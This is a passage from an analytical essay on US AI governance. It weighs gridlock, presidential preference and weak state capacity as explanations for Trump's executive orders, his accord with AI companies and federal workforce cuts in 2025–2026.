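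### Kagan's case for presidential direction

Moe and Howell explain how a president can get around Congress. Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later became a Supreme Court justice, argued that this can be good. Her *Presidential Administration* (2001) describes how Clinton increasingly told agencies what to do through formal directives and then announced the results as his own.

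Gridlock is central to Kagan's account. The public and the press expect a president to solve national problems, and those expectations have grown faster than the president's power to meet them. The obvious way to respond is to pass laws, but that became harder as the parties moved apart and divided government became normal. Different parties controlled the presidency and Congress for 90 percent of the years between 1980 and 2000. After Democrats lost Congress in the 1994 election, the number of directives Clinton issued each year rose almost fourfold, with a lag of about a year. Many of them pursued goals from bills that had stalled. Congress rarely undid them, though it stopped Clinton's national education tests by barring the Education Department from spending money on them.

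Kagan offers good evidence about one president, Clinton. She acknowledges a study that found fewer formal executive orders under divided government, but replies that it missed the unnumbered memoranda Clinton often used.

Kagan defends the practice because she thinks it gives government accountability and what Alexander Hamilton called "energy". Voters can more easily tell who is responsible when a president openly directs an agency. The president also answers to a national electorate, unlike agency staff or the members of a congressional committee. A single leader can set priorities across many agencies and push them to act on new problems that they tend to avoid when left alone. Kagan accepts that this energy can serve bad policies as easily as good ones, but thinks a government unable to respond is the greater danger.

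AI seems to be a strong case for presidential energy, because hacking, biological weapons and export controls belong to different departments, and only the White House can easily make those departments work together. The case for accountability is much weaker. Kagan's argument depends on openness, and she warns that a president who directs agencies in secret has more freedom to favor narrow interests. Voters cannot easily judge decisions they cannot read, such as the unpublished testing framework and the letter to Anthropic.

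Later critics doubt Kagan's assumptions about presidents. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) holds that Kagan was right about the benefits but wrong about the risks, because White House staff care about the president's agenda and only the agency is committed to the statute it administers. Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, objects that Kagan assumes presidents want agencies to do their jobs well, though some have deliberately weakened them.

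### The pacing problem

Even a Congress that agreed on AI might act too late. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and put Claude Fable 5 on general release about two months later, in June. Few bills become law that fast. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, passed the House by 409 votes to 2. It still took four months from its introduction in January 2025 to Trump's signature in May, and its sponsors had already tried in the previous Congress. At that pace, a bill introduced the day Mythos was announced would have become law in August, after Fable 5 had been released, withdrawn and restored.

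Congress is also often in recess. As of September 14, 2026, the House was due to leave at the end of the week and return in early November, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Trump and the six companies signed their accord on September 29, during the planned recess.

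Congress can move quickly when enough members agree. In March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion roughly a week after Senate Republicans released the first version. This suggests that much of the delay on AI comes from disagreement rather than the legislative process. Congress also does not need to legislate for every model. It could pass one statute that tells an agency what to protect against and, because models change quickly, leaves the agency to set and update the technical tests. The pace of AI development is therefore a poor reason to let the president decide what the rules are for.

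Rapid technological change and gridlock can make each other worse. New technology can make a law less effective even if its text stays the same. Suppose better models gradually weaken the policy at 32 until it is effectively at 29. In January 2027, Congress still could not tighten it, because the override pivot, at 28, would oppose any stricter policy. If the policy slipped to 22, the override pivot would accept anything up to 34, and Congress could pass a much stricter law over Trump's veto. The theory therefore predicts a long period in which only the president can respond, possibly followed by a sudden large change. An AI disaster might have the same effect more quickly.

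### AI does not fit on one line

The example assumes that everyone can be placed on one scale, with all the Democrats at the stricter end. AI divides both parties, and the arguments are about more than strictness. Everett reported that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws split Republicans in 2025, and that this kept it out of that year's defense policy bill. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opposed the moratorium but wanted Congress to act on AI.

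Adding a second issue can make a deal possible. Let another scale run from 0, where states regulate AI freely, to 100, where federal law displaces every state AI law. Existing policy is at 32 for strictness and 10 for preemption. A bill offers stricter federal rules, at 50, in return for some preemption, at 35. If people care equally about both issues, each prefers the policy at the shorter straight-line distance from their own position:

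| | Position (strictness, preemption) | Distance to existing policy | Distance to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 20, 90 | 81 | 63 |
| Republican senator needed for 60 votes | 40, 60 | 51 | 27 |
| House median | 60, 20 | 30 | 18 |

All three prefer the bill, and Trump signs it. If strictness were the only issue, no bill could have changed the policy in either direction, because any change Trump would sign would be looser than existing law, and the House would reject it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an opening for light regulation because Congress is eager to regulate and the president is ready to veto. A deal like this one may support that view.

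This objection seriously weakens the exact gridlock interval, which should not be used to forecast whether a particular AI bill will pass, but it weakens the broader theory less. Tsebelis uses the winset partly because it also works with several issues, and a package must still satisfy every veto player. A second issue can also break up a coalition. The deal in the table would fail if the median House member cared far more about state powers than about strictness.

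### Why a president would want to act

The pivot model explains why a law stays the same, but not why a president would want to change the policy. A president who likes the existing law can leave it alone, however gridlocked Congress is. To explain the motive, Moe and Howell assume that presidents seek power because they want to be remembered as strong leaders. Kagan points to the expectations of the public and the press. Both explanations are plausible, but presidents would have these motives even if Congress worked well. Gridlock may affect whether a president chooses an order or a bill without being the reason the president acts.

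Vance's stated preference for working with AI companies over regulating them also makes it hard to believe that Congress has held Trump back. A president who wanted tougher rules would probably have asked Congress for a bill and, when it didn't pass, used existing statutes as aggressively as possible. The export-control letter came closest to this, but Commerce withdrew it within three weeks.

The president also contributes to the gridlock. From January 2027, a stricter bill in the example fails only because Trump vetoes it and enough Republicans vote to sustain the veto. If he then issues an order on the same subject, he will be acting on an issue where his own veto stopped Congress from legislating.

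## The view that presidents act by preference, and what the data show

The main rival to the gridlock explanation is that presidents act alone because an order gives them something a statute would not, and that they would do so even with a friendly Congress. This view starts from cases in which a president could have had a law, as when a president vetoes a bill on AI and then signs an order on the same subject.

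Trump's record in 2025 gives this view some support, because he signed many orders even though Republicans held both chambers all year. His January order on American leadership in AI was number 14179 and his December order against state AI laws was number 14365, so he signed 186 orders in less than eleven months. *Power without Persuasion* (Howell 2003) counts 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, or about 130 a year, and that average includes the peak during the Great Depression. But a party with a narrow majority can be deadlocked too, so Trump's total is consistent with both explanations.

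### What an order gives a president

An order lets the president control the details. Howell gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress was ready to create an independent commission, but Richard Nixon acted first and set up the agency as a body answering to the president. John F. Kennedy's Peace Corps fits the gridlock explanation better. Attempts to create a similar program in Congress had failed three years in a row when Kennedy set it up himself and paid for it from discretionary funds. A simple count of presidential actions would not distinguish between the two cases, which is a problem for the statistical studies discussed below.

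A president may also want to be seen acting. In *False Front* (2024), Kenneth Lowande argues that voters expect presidents to solve every major problem, although the American political system gives them few means to do so. He argues that because no other elected official is better placed to respond, presidents sign orders that look like solutions but are often weak or empty. In *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?*, Lowande tells the political scientist Matt Grossmann that presidents often use such actions to claim credit. This can win them news coverage and the support of organized groups for a while, but the public may lose faith when little changes.

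The September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence" is easy to read this way, since it changed the government's vocabulary and required nothing of companies. The June 2026 order fits that reading less well, because Trump gave several agencies real work with short deadlines.

Evidence suggests that presidents lose support when they act alone. In *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict*, Reeves and Rogowski ran survey experiments on three policy areas with a national sample of Americans. People reacted worse to a president who acted alone than to one who accepted the existing policy, even if they shared the president's views. Displaying unilateral power therefore seems a poor way to win popularity. Lowande's argument could still hold despite this drawback, because a president may care more about a few organized groups than about the average voter, and real orders come with publicity that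 a survey question lacks.

Lowande's argument is also difficult to test, because the text of a weak order often doesn't show why it is weak. The president may have wanted only the ceremony, or may have wanted a real change but lacked the legal power to make it.

Finally, a president can use an order to keep someone else from making the rule. In 1992 George H. W. Bush opposed a bill that would have limited officials' power to ban funding for certain medical research. According to Bailey and Rottinghaus's *Reexamining the Use of Unilateral Orders*, he created a fetal tissue bank by executive order to keep Congress from overriding his veto. The bank gave wavering members of Congress a reason to let the veto stand, since the president was already doing something for researchers.

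Orders and voluntary deals on AI could relieve Congress of pressure in the same way. A senator who is unsure about binding rules can point out that six companies have already promised to hire outside auditors, and that the first deadlines fall within weeks. The argument is plausible because legislators often like to avoid difficult votes. But a president can also increase the pressure on Congress, as Franklin Roosevelt did with his 1942 threat over farm prices. Nobody can count the bills that members would have written if a president had done nothing, so the evidence is mostly individual cases.

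### Do presidents sign more orders when Congress opposes them?

If presidents mainly use orders to get around a hostile Congress, they should sign more of them under divided government. Political scientists call this the evasion hypothesis, and the press usually gives the same explanation. Howell's theory implies instead that a president should hold back under divided government, because an opposed Congress is more likely to retaliate, and should act more freely when the majority in Congress is small and fragmented.

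Researchers have tested these predictions by counting presidential directives. Howell counted significant orders, those that the news media, Congress or the courts noticed. Chiou and Rothenberg (2017), in *The Enigma of Presidential Power*, combined 19 sources, including newspapers, law reviews and histories, into a single score for each order's importance. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, went back to 1905 and left out only ceremonial orders, such as those creating flags. Kaufman and Rogowski (2023), in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, collected 33,921 directives of many kinds. They trained a model on Chiou and Rothenberg's scores and some hand-coded documents to identify the most significant 18 percent.

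| Study | What it counts | Years | Under divided government or greater disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell | Significant executive orders | Postwar | Fewer |
| Chiou and Rothenberg | Executive orders scored for importance | 1947–2002 | Fewer |
| Bolton and Thrower | Non-ceremonial executive orders | 1905–1944 | 55% more |
| Bolton and Thrower | Non-ceremonial executive orders | 1945–2013 | 10% fewer |
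| Kaufman and Rogowski | Significant executive orders | 1946–2020 | About 5% fewer, which could be chance |
| Kaufman and Rogowski | Significant directives of all kinds | 1946–2020 | About 25% more |

Before 1945, presidents issued more executive orders under divided government than under unified government. Since then, they have issued slightly fewer under divided government, but have still taken more unilateral action overall, counting memoranda and other directives.

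### Why the period matters

Bolton and Thrower explain the change around 1945 by legislative capacity, meaning whether Congress has the staff and information to write detailed laws and oversee agencies. The committees of both chambers employed slightly more than 300 people in 1914 and now employ over 3,000. Congress has to write vague laws when it lacks staff, and a president can use that vagueness against the legislators who wrote them. More staff allows Congress to give a president who opposes it less room to act.

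They tested this by letting the effect of divided government vary with the number of committee staff. In their model, divided government multiplies the yearly number of orders by *e* raised to the power

1.68 − 0.24 × ln(committee staff).

With 300 staff, the exponent is about 0.31, or roughly 36 percent more orders. With around 1,100 staff, it is close to zero. With 3,000, it is about −0.24, or roughly 21 percent fewer orders. The pattern is similar when Congress's spending on itself is used instead of its staff.

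The evidence is suggestive but more limited than these figures make it look. Only six years between 1905 and 1944 had divided government. Bolton and Thrower also tested two measures that vary more, the ideological distance between the president and Congress and the share of seats held by the president's party, and both gave results in the same direction. The postwar result is less secure, because the 10 percent drop is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard if the second period starts in 1946 instead of 1945. Bolton and Thrower also had to estimate staff numbers for most years before 1970 from the years on either side.

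Bolton and Thrower extended the argument to thousands of orders by state governors, whose legislatures differ greatly in staff and powers, in *Checks in the Balance* (2021). They conclude that governors, like presidents, get around opposing legislatures more easily when those legislatures are weak. Barber et al. (2019) similarly argue that governors hold back where legislatures can retaliate. The states are a useful check because researchers can compare many of them in the same year, so the result does not depend on whatever else changed in Washington in the 1940s.

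According to this work, a Congress that cannot pass a law may still be able to obstruct a president, a distinction the gridlock view tends to overlook. Chiou and Rothenberg also emphasize the powers Congress has besides passing statutes. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings on the White House's AI deals and demand documents without Republican votes. If Bolton and Thrower are right, this could restrain Trump more than the stalled bills do, provided the committees have staff who understand AI.

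### Why it matters which orders count

A president can often choose what to call a directive, and directives with different names can have the same legal effect. The law requires the government to publish executive orders and proclamations in the Federal Register, but not most memoranda, which also get less news coverage. One of the best-known unilateral actions of Barack Obama's presidency, the program to shield from deportation people brought to the country illegally as children, was issued as a Homeland Security memorandum.

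Kaufman and Rogowski found that presidents used an executive order or proclamation for 68 percent of significant directives under unified government and 58 percent under divided government. The gap shrinks to between four and seven percentage points after accounting for differences between presidents, subjects and other conditions. Significant memoranda and other less visible directives were almost 50 percent more common under divided government, more than offsetting any fall in executive orders. Researchers who count only executive orders will therefore tend to mistake a switch to other directives for restraint.

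This is the best evidence for the evasion hypothesis, but it has limits. Kaufman and Rogowski point out that their data cannot show that divided government caused the change. The data also omit directives that a president considered and dropped. The year 2020 was unusual, with 309 significant directives compared with an average of 80. Leaving it out does not reverse the pattern, though some estimates become less precise.

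A more direct test of the gridlock model is whether presidents act more when the gridlock interval is wider, because Congress can then reverse fewer policies. Ashton (2017) ran this test for years before and after the Second World War in *Congress and the Unilateral Presidency*, a master's thesis at the University of Virginia. Ashton measured the interval as the distance between the legislator on the left and the legislator on the right whose votes decide a veto override. The interval's width had no substantial relationship to the number of executive orders, but presidents issued fewer orders when they were further from the majority party in Congress. The result is weak evidence against the view that gridlock alone produces orders, because it comes from a single thesis that counts only executive orders.

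Presidents seem to adjust how often and how visibly they act in response to Congress, but the studies do not support the simple claim that they sign executive orders because Congress blocks them. The effects are fairly small. In Bolton and Thrower's postwar data, executive orders fall by 10 percent under divided government, which is close to the 12 percent rise in a departing president's final year. Most of the reasons why a president acts on a particular subject must come from something other than relations with Congress.

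Counting executive orders is also a poor way to measure power over AI, because it would miss the export-control letter to Anthropic, the harshest federal action against an AI developer in 2026. Kaufman and Rogowski's findings suggest that Trump will turn to less visible tools once Democrats control Congress. But he was already relying on letters, phone calls and an unpublished testing framework while Republicans held both chambers, so fear of a hostile Congress cannot be the main reason he used them.

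### A test case: the order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice failed to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill. Senators rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 in July to drop it. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense policy bill, but divisions among Republicans kept the moratorium out.

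*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) could not do what the moratorium would have done, because a president has no general power to cancel state laws. Trump instead told federal officials to pressure the states in several ways.

He gave the attorney general 30 days to create a litigation task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. Creating the task force did not make any state law unenforceable, and the order gave its lawyers no new grounds for a lawsuit. They still have to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal one.

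Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of the money in a $42 billion broadband program. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants. This pressure most clearly affected bills that had not yet passed, such as the Utah bill that Ko and Stroud cite, though industry also opposed that bill. It did not deter New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's law on frontier models about a week after Trump signed the order.

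In the order's third main element, Trump told two White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with his policy but leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety and the states' own use of AI. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. The bipartisan discussion draft on preemption followed in June, but Congress had not enacted it by the November election.

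None of these measures had given Trump the uniform national policy he wanted. The most visible result was that some state legislators became more cautious.

### Which explanation fits the order?

The timing closely fits the gridlock view. Trump first tried to get legislation through Congress, or at least let his allies try, and signed the order within days of the second failure. He also presented it as a temporary measure until Congress set a national standard. Congress did not reverse the order, as Moe and Howell's theory would predict.

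Trump's order opens by citing "the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws" without naming a particular statute there. Bailey and Rottinghaus studied more than 5,000 orders and proclamations and found that presidents cite authority from Congress more often when Congress is strong, and their own authority more often when it is weak. Republicans had small and divided majorities in 2025, so the general wording fits this pattern, but it is only a hint because many orders open with the same formula.

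The way the moratorium failed fits the gridlock view less well. The budget bill was exempt from the filibuster, so the moratorium's supporters needed only a simple majority in the Senate, and the president was on their side. The model in the previous section is most useful when a majority wants to change the law and a minority or a veto stops it, but here the majority itself gave up on the change. This still counts as gridlock in the broad sense that no change could win the approvals it needed. But acting because Congress cannot reach a decision is importantly different from acting because the president dislikes the decision Congress made. Trump revived much the same idea that the Senate had just rejected when he tied broadband money to state AI laws.

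The purpose of the order also fits the preference view. In December 2025 the states were filling the gap left by Congress, and Trump's main aim was to stop them from making rules. The order did not replace those rules with federal duties for AI developers, though it did tell the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for what companies must disclose about their models. A president who mainly wanted to fill the gap would probably have started with the federal rules.

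Lowande's argument in *Civic courage in an age of executive action* explains why an order with so little immediate legal force could matter. He points out that no president has the resources to enforce every order against everyone, so presidents depend on states, businesses and others to behave as if the president has the powers the order claims. A state legislator who drops a bill for fear of losing broadband money has done what Trump wanted before any agency withholds funding. An order issued for display can still change behavior as long as people believe the threat, though New York's decision shows that not everyone did.

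Defenders of the gridlock view can reply that Trump also used the order to ask Congress for a law, which a president who simply preferred to act alone would have no reason to do. He clearly wanted a statute, and a preemption statute would have given him more than any order could. This is a good reply to the strongest version of the preference view, in which presidents avoid Congress whenever they can.

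Trump's request that Congress preempt state AI rules is weaker evidence against the more modest version of this view, in which presidents choose whichever tool gets them the result they want. A president cannot preempt state rules alone, so Trump had to ask. The safety of frontier models is a better test, because there he could have asked for a statute or settled for less. In September 2026 he settled for voluntary promises from the companies, which he could get without Congress.

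## The view that the government's weakness lies in carrying decisions out

Voluntary promises also suit a government that would struggle to enforce binding rules. On this view, the government's ability to carry out a decision matters more than whether Congress or the president makes it. The view has supporters across the political spectrum, many of whom developed it by studying tax forms, harbors and unemployment benefits.

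### Two kinds of state power

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do anything to anyone, but had trouble reaching most subjects. A modern democracy cannot simply seize its opponents' property, but it can tax nearly everyone's wages before they are paid, which no state could do before about 1850.

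| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (modern capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (the Soviet Union) |

Americans who worry about state capacity think their government has less infrastructural power than its place in this table implies. Frontier AI is an unusual case because a few companies run the leading models on servers they control, so one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The government would have needed far more infrastructural power to find out independently how dangerous those models were.

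### Vetocracy

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the American system a "vetocracy" in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), meaning that checks and balances make it extremely difficult for an electoral majority to reach collective decisions. Tsebelis had already explained how veto players stop bills. Fukuyama's more distinctive claim is that the vetoes continue after a bill becomes law.

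In the 1960s and 1970s Congress created many new agencies but did not trust them with strong enforcement powers. It encouraged private parties to sue instead, and the number of such cases rose from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. A group that loses a vote can therefore continue its opposition in court. The Port of Oakland began planning in the 1970s to dredge its harbor for larger ships. It needed approval from many federal and state agencies, and opponents challenged one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud. The final plan came in 1994 and cost many times the original estimate.

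Fukuyama describes a spiral in which people distrust agencies, so Congress and the courts bind them with detailed rules. The rules make the agencies slower and less sensible, and people then trust them even less.

### Hiring and buying

In 2017 the Defense Digital Service, a small technology team in the Pentagon, held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. The personnel office did not connect the programming tools on Cable's résumé with the job description and rejected him in the first round. When the team objected, the office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

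Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, uses federal hiring to show how a good rule can go wrong. Jennifer Pahlka founded the nonprofit Code for America and helped set up the US Digital Service, a White House technology team. Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883 to make officials hire people for their skills rather than their connections. Personnel offices now protect themselves by keeping expert judgment out of the early rounds of hiring. Many officials wrongly believe that the law forbids data scientists to assess other data scientists. A trial that used experts as assessors produced better hires.

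The Biden administration began a hiring drive for AI specialists in 2023 and let agencies skip some of the usual steps. A year later, Pahlka judged that the drive was falling short. Many people blamed low federal pay, but Pahlka replied that agencies mostly need people who can use existing models well, and that such people are fairly common. This argument is convincing for a benefits office but less so for an office that tests frontier models, because that office competes with the developers for the same few specialists.

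Agencies that cannot hire people tend to buy from vendors instead. When Pahlka worked with California's employment department in 2020, it had about 5,000 employees, and nobody understood how all its computer systems worked together. The department had spent eleven years trying to buy a new system. Officials in this position ask their vendors what the agency needs, and the vendors usually recommend another contract.

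The government also buys slowly. AEI's *Rituals over Results* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found a median administrative lead time of 255 days for large Defense Department awards, after an increase of nearly 70 days between 2019 and 2022. An AI model bought on that schedule could easily be behind the most advanced models by the time it arrived.

### Procedure and the courts

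*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) traces how the steps required to make a regulation multiplied. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency had to publish a notice, take comments and give a "concise general statement" of its reasons. By the 1970s judges also expected it to disclose its evidence, answer every important comment, and start again if the final rule differed too much from the proposal. Congress added laws on open records and open meetings. Ronald Reagan then required agencies to submit major rules for a White House review of their costs and benefits, which Bill Clinton kept. In the 1990s Congress required more analysis of the effects on small businesses and more consultation with state and local governments.

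Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, attributes the trouble to the combined effect of these steps, which he does not consider unreasonable individually. Pahlka cites a GAO estimate that a rule with public comment takes four years on average. At that pace, an agency that started a rule when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would finish around November 2026.

This mechanism relates most directly to how presidents have handled AI. An official who faces years of procedure has a strong reason to send a letter or negotiate a promise instead, since neither usually goes through public comment.

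### Rules that harden on the way down

In *Recoding America* (2023), Pahlka argues that American officials hand a policy to the people who must build the program only after writing it, when it is too late to learn from them. The later essay on AI describes what happens between the writing and the building as a "cascade of rigidity".

Under the federal law on information security, software teams are supposed to choose the relevant protective measures from a list of about 300. Several layers of managers must then approve the choice, and few of them know enough to defend leaving anything out. Because a missing measure will look like negligence if something goes wrong, the managers insist on all 300, which can add months or years and leaves less time for testing. The software can end up less secure than if the team had used its own judgment. Pahlka borrows the word "vetocracy" for this approval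 process because a single person can block a decision to accept a risk.

Pahlka expected the same from the safeguards in Biden's 2023 order. One health official, worried about AI, had already told researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", a word that covers most basic data analysis. The Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and the new safeguards, read literally, seemed to require letting people opt out of this.

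The essay is about the government's own use of AI, so it does not show that rules for developers would fail in the same way. But an office that tests models must follow the same government rules when it hires engineers, buys computers and secures its software.

Pahlka also gives a successful example, the Internal Revenue Service's trial tool for filing taxes. An in-house team built it, and 90 percent of the users surveyed rated it excellent or above average. Around the same time, the Education Department, relying on rigid contracts, mishandled a new form for student aid and lost track of 70,000 emails. Both agencies operated under the same Congress and president, which suggests that leadership and staff can make a large difference even without new laws.

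### Patched-together programs

Steven Teles (2012), a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Kludgeocracy* that American government has become a collection of kludges, clumsy fixes that work for the time being. He compares each veto point in Congress to a toll booth, where the legislator in charge lets a bill through in return for something, often a promise to leave some favored program alone. New programs therefore go on top of old ones instead of replacing them, and several agencies or levels of government end up sharing a job. For example, after Hurricane Katrina, Senator Susan Collins found confusion about who was in charge of the levees in New Orleans.

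If Teles is right, the veto points that block some bills also make enacted laws harder to administer, so gridlock and weak capacity are not separate explanations.

Executive orders do not have to clear the veto points in Congress, but the June 2026 order on AI still produced a patchwork. This happened because a president without a new statute has to divide the work among agencies that already have the authority and the staff.

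### Who holds this view

The argument has unusually varied supporters. The economist Tyler Cowen proposed "state capacity libertarianism" in a blog post in January 2020. He favored free markets and thought America had too much regulation, but argued that markets also need a state strong enough to build infrastructure and protect public health. Brink Lindsey, another writer with a libertarian background, published a related argument in 2021 with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that has also published Bagley and Pahlka. National Review's *Francis Fukuyama on the Historical Roots of America’s Dysfunctional Government* recommended both Fukuyama and Teles to the magazine's conservative readers.

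On the left, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson wrote *Abundance* (2025) mainly for fellow liberals. They argue that rules Democrats made to protect neighborhoods and the environment now stop Democratic states from building enough housing, clean energy and railways.

These writers agree far more about why government fails than about what it should do. Bagley wants agencies to act vigorously on climate change and inequality, and Cowen does not share that program. Calling for more state capacity therefore does not settle whether a frontier model should need a license. Someone who opposes licensing could still want a strong testing office, because good tests might show that most models need no special rules.

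Others on the left doubt the diagnosis. Crooked Media's *Why Does the U.S. Suck at Building Things?* raises the possibility that powerful interests, rather than red tape, are the real obstacle. The phone calls that halted the May 2026 signing and the shorter review period that followed fit this view better than Bagley's.

### How weak capacity could lead to executive action

Weak state capacity might favor the president in two ways, even though the president depends on the same agencies that would carry out a statute.

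Congress guards its right to write its own laws, so it needs its own experts. In parliamentary systems, as Fukuyama points out, ministries draft much of the legislation with help from permanent civil servants. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority closed it and cut House committee staff by about a third. A House member can employ only 18 permanent staff, a limit that dates from the 1970s. These staff cover everything from farm subsidies to AI and spend much of their time helping constituents. The Government Accountability Office has since expanded its own science and technology team, and private fellowships place some technologists in congressional offices.

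A committee that cannot define a dangerous model may leave the definition to an agency, which gives the president the kind of opening that Bolton and Thrower describe. Without its own experts, Congress would also struggle to judge whether the agency chose well.

But a lack of experts better explains why laws are vague than why Congress fails to pass them. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws took little technical knowledge to write, and it failed because members of Congress disagreed about it.

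Presidents who doubt that an agency can do a job may also ask companies to do it. Under the September 2026 accord, for example, AI developers will hire their own auditors. Federal inspectors could have done these audits only if the government had enough people who understand frontier models.

Outsourcing can also be a political choice. Teles describes how Republicans under George W. Bush agreed to a drug benefit for the elderly on the condition that private plans run it, although Medicare already had a system for paying medical bills. They wanted to involve business and make it harder for voters to credit the government. Vance's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them suggests a similar motive in 2026. A request to Congress for a large federal inspection staff would be better evidence that Trump wanted the government to do the work but lacked the means.

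### Objections and replies

Defenders of procedure argue that it protects the public. Agencies have great power and unelected staff, so they need public comment and judicial review to be legitimate. Without these checks, an industry might also quietly capture the agency that regulates it.

Bagley concedes that procedures bring real benefits but thinks that lawyers exaggerate them. Congress and the president can still restrain an agency that faces fewer legal hurdles. Delay especially helps companies that would lose from a new rule, and Bagley points out that Republicans in Congress have proposed extra procedures because they expect them to stop regulations. But he admits that there is little good evidence about what most procedures do, so his case for removing any particular one is weaker than his case for being skeptical of procedures in general.

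Bagley was writing during Trump's first term, when liberals were using administrative law to resist the president, and answered that "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not." Trump's return has made that reply harder to accept. In September 2025 a federal court in California ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to fire their newer employees and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act. In that case, which the government appealed, a procedural law was protecting the staff on whom state capacity depends.

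The government also used too little procedure in one AI decision, the export-control letter to Anthropic, which no other agency reviewed. Even a review far shorter than four years might have prevented the mistake, if it was one.

A different objection is that a capable state can do harm more effectively. Mann warned that infrastructural power makes despotic power over individuals and minorities more likely. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* develops the warning for wartime, but adds that connections between state and society also give companies and civic groups ways to contest what the government does. An office that can test every frontier model could find dangers that a company missed, but it could also help a president punish a company he dislikes. Capacity is safer where the law limits its use, which is an argument for having a statute as well as good administrators.

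State capacity is hard to measure. Pahlka judges it by whether a government achieves its goals, but by that test a government can appear more capable by aiming lower. Researchers can also easily argue in a circle, blaming a failure on weak capacity and then citing the failure as proof. They can avoid this by looking at staff, money and time before they know the result. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) looked for limits on these resources in North Carolina's AI policy, using official documents and interviews with nine members of the state's AI council. Members described making decisions with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had. Their accounts are useful but do not provide a number for comparing governments.

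### The federal workforce in 2025 and 2026

Headcount is the easiest part of capacity to measure, and it fell sharply in 2025. Trump froze most hiring, offered employees paid leave if they agreed to resign, and told agencies to prepare layoffs. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 large agencies, all of which shrank. About 378,000 people left them and 127,000 joined. The table shows the agencies with the clearest roles in AI policy.

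| Agency | Work that matters for AI | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI, export controls | 48,804 | 41,606 | −14.7% |
| Defense | Military networks | 778,188 | 695,248 | −10.7% |
| Energy | Genesis Mission | 17,607 | 12,431 | −29.4% |
| Homeland Security | Civilian network defense | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% |
| Treasury | Clearinghouse for software flaws | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
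| General Services Administration | Government-wide purchasing | 13,391 | 8,467 | −36.8% |
| Office of Personnel Management | Hiring rules | 3,037 | 2,006 | −33.9% |
| All 22 agencies | | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% |

These totals do not show what happened to the offices that handle AI. Homeland Security barely shrank, for example, but the hiring freeze exempted immigration enforcement, so the department's total could hide losses elsewhere in it. The deep cuts at the purchasing and personnel agencies are harder to interpret. Having fewer people to approve hiring and purchases could speed up both, but only if the government also removes the steps those people used to handle.

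The decline then slowed. The Office of Personnel Management's *Workforce Changes* puts the net loss since Trump took office at 258,108 employees as of September 2026, with some Defense data missing. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad 2026) found that people left at about the usual rate between January and August 2026, while permanent hiring was still about a quarter below normal. Hiring varied widely by agency. NASA made nearly five times its usual number of permanent hires, while the Treasury made about 200, down from its usual total of more than 6,000.

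Supporters of the cuts regard a smaller workforce as a success in itself. When figures showed the fewest federal employees since 1966, Senator Mike Lee of Utah wrote "I voted for this" (The Washington Times, 2026). Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce* stresses that most people left voluntarily. That is formally true in GAO's figures, which show that 83 percent of those who left resigned or retired and only about 2 percent were laid off.

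Critics reply that many resigned under pressure. The left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), in *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, blames the rushed cuts for delays in services such as hurricane repairs and the removal of lead from schools. Kettl (2026), in *The number of federal employees is down*, argues that the government has lost experts even faster than staff overall. He also notes that Trump's second term began with about as many federal employees as under Reagan, although the population had grown considerably. Akram (2026), in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, similarly considers the loss of expertise more important than the number of employees who left.

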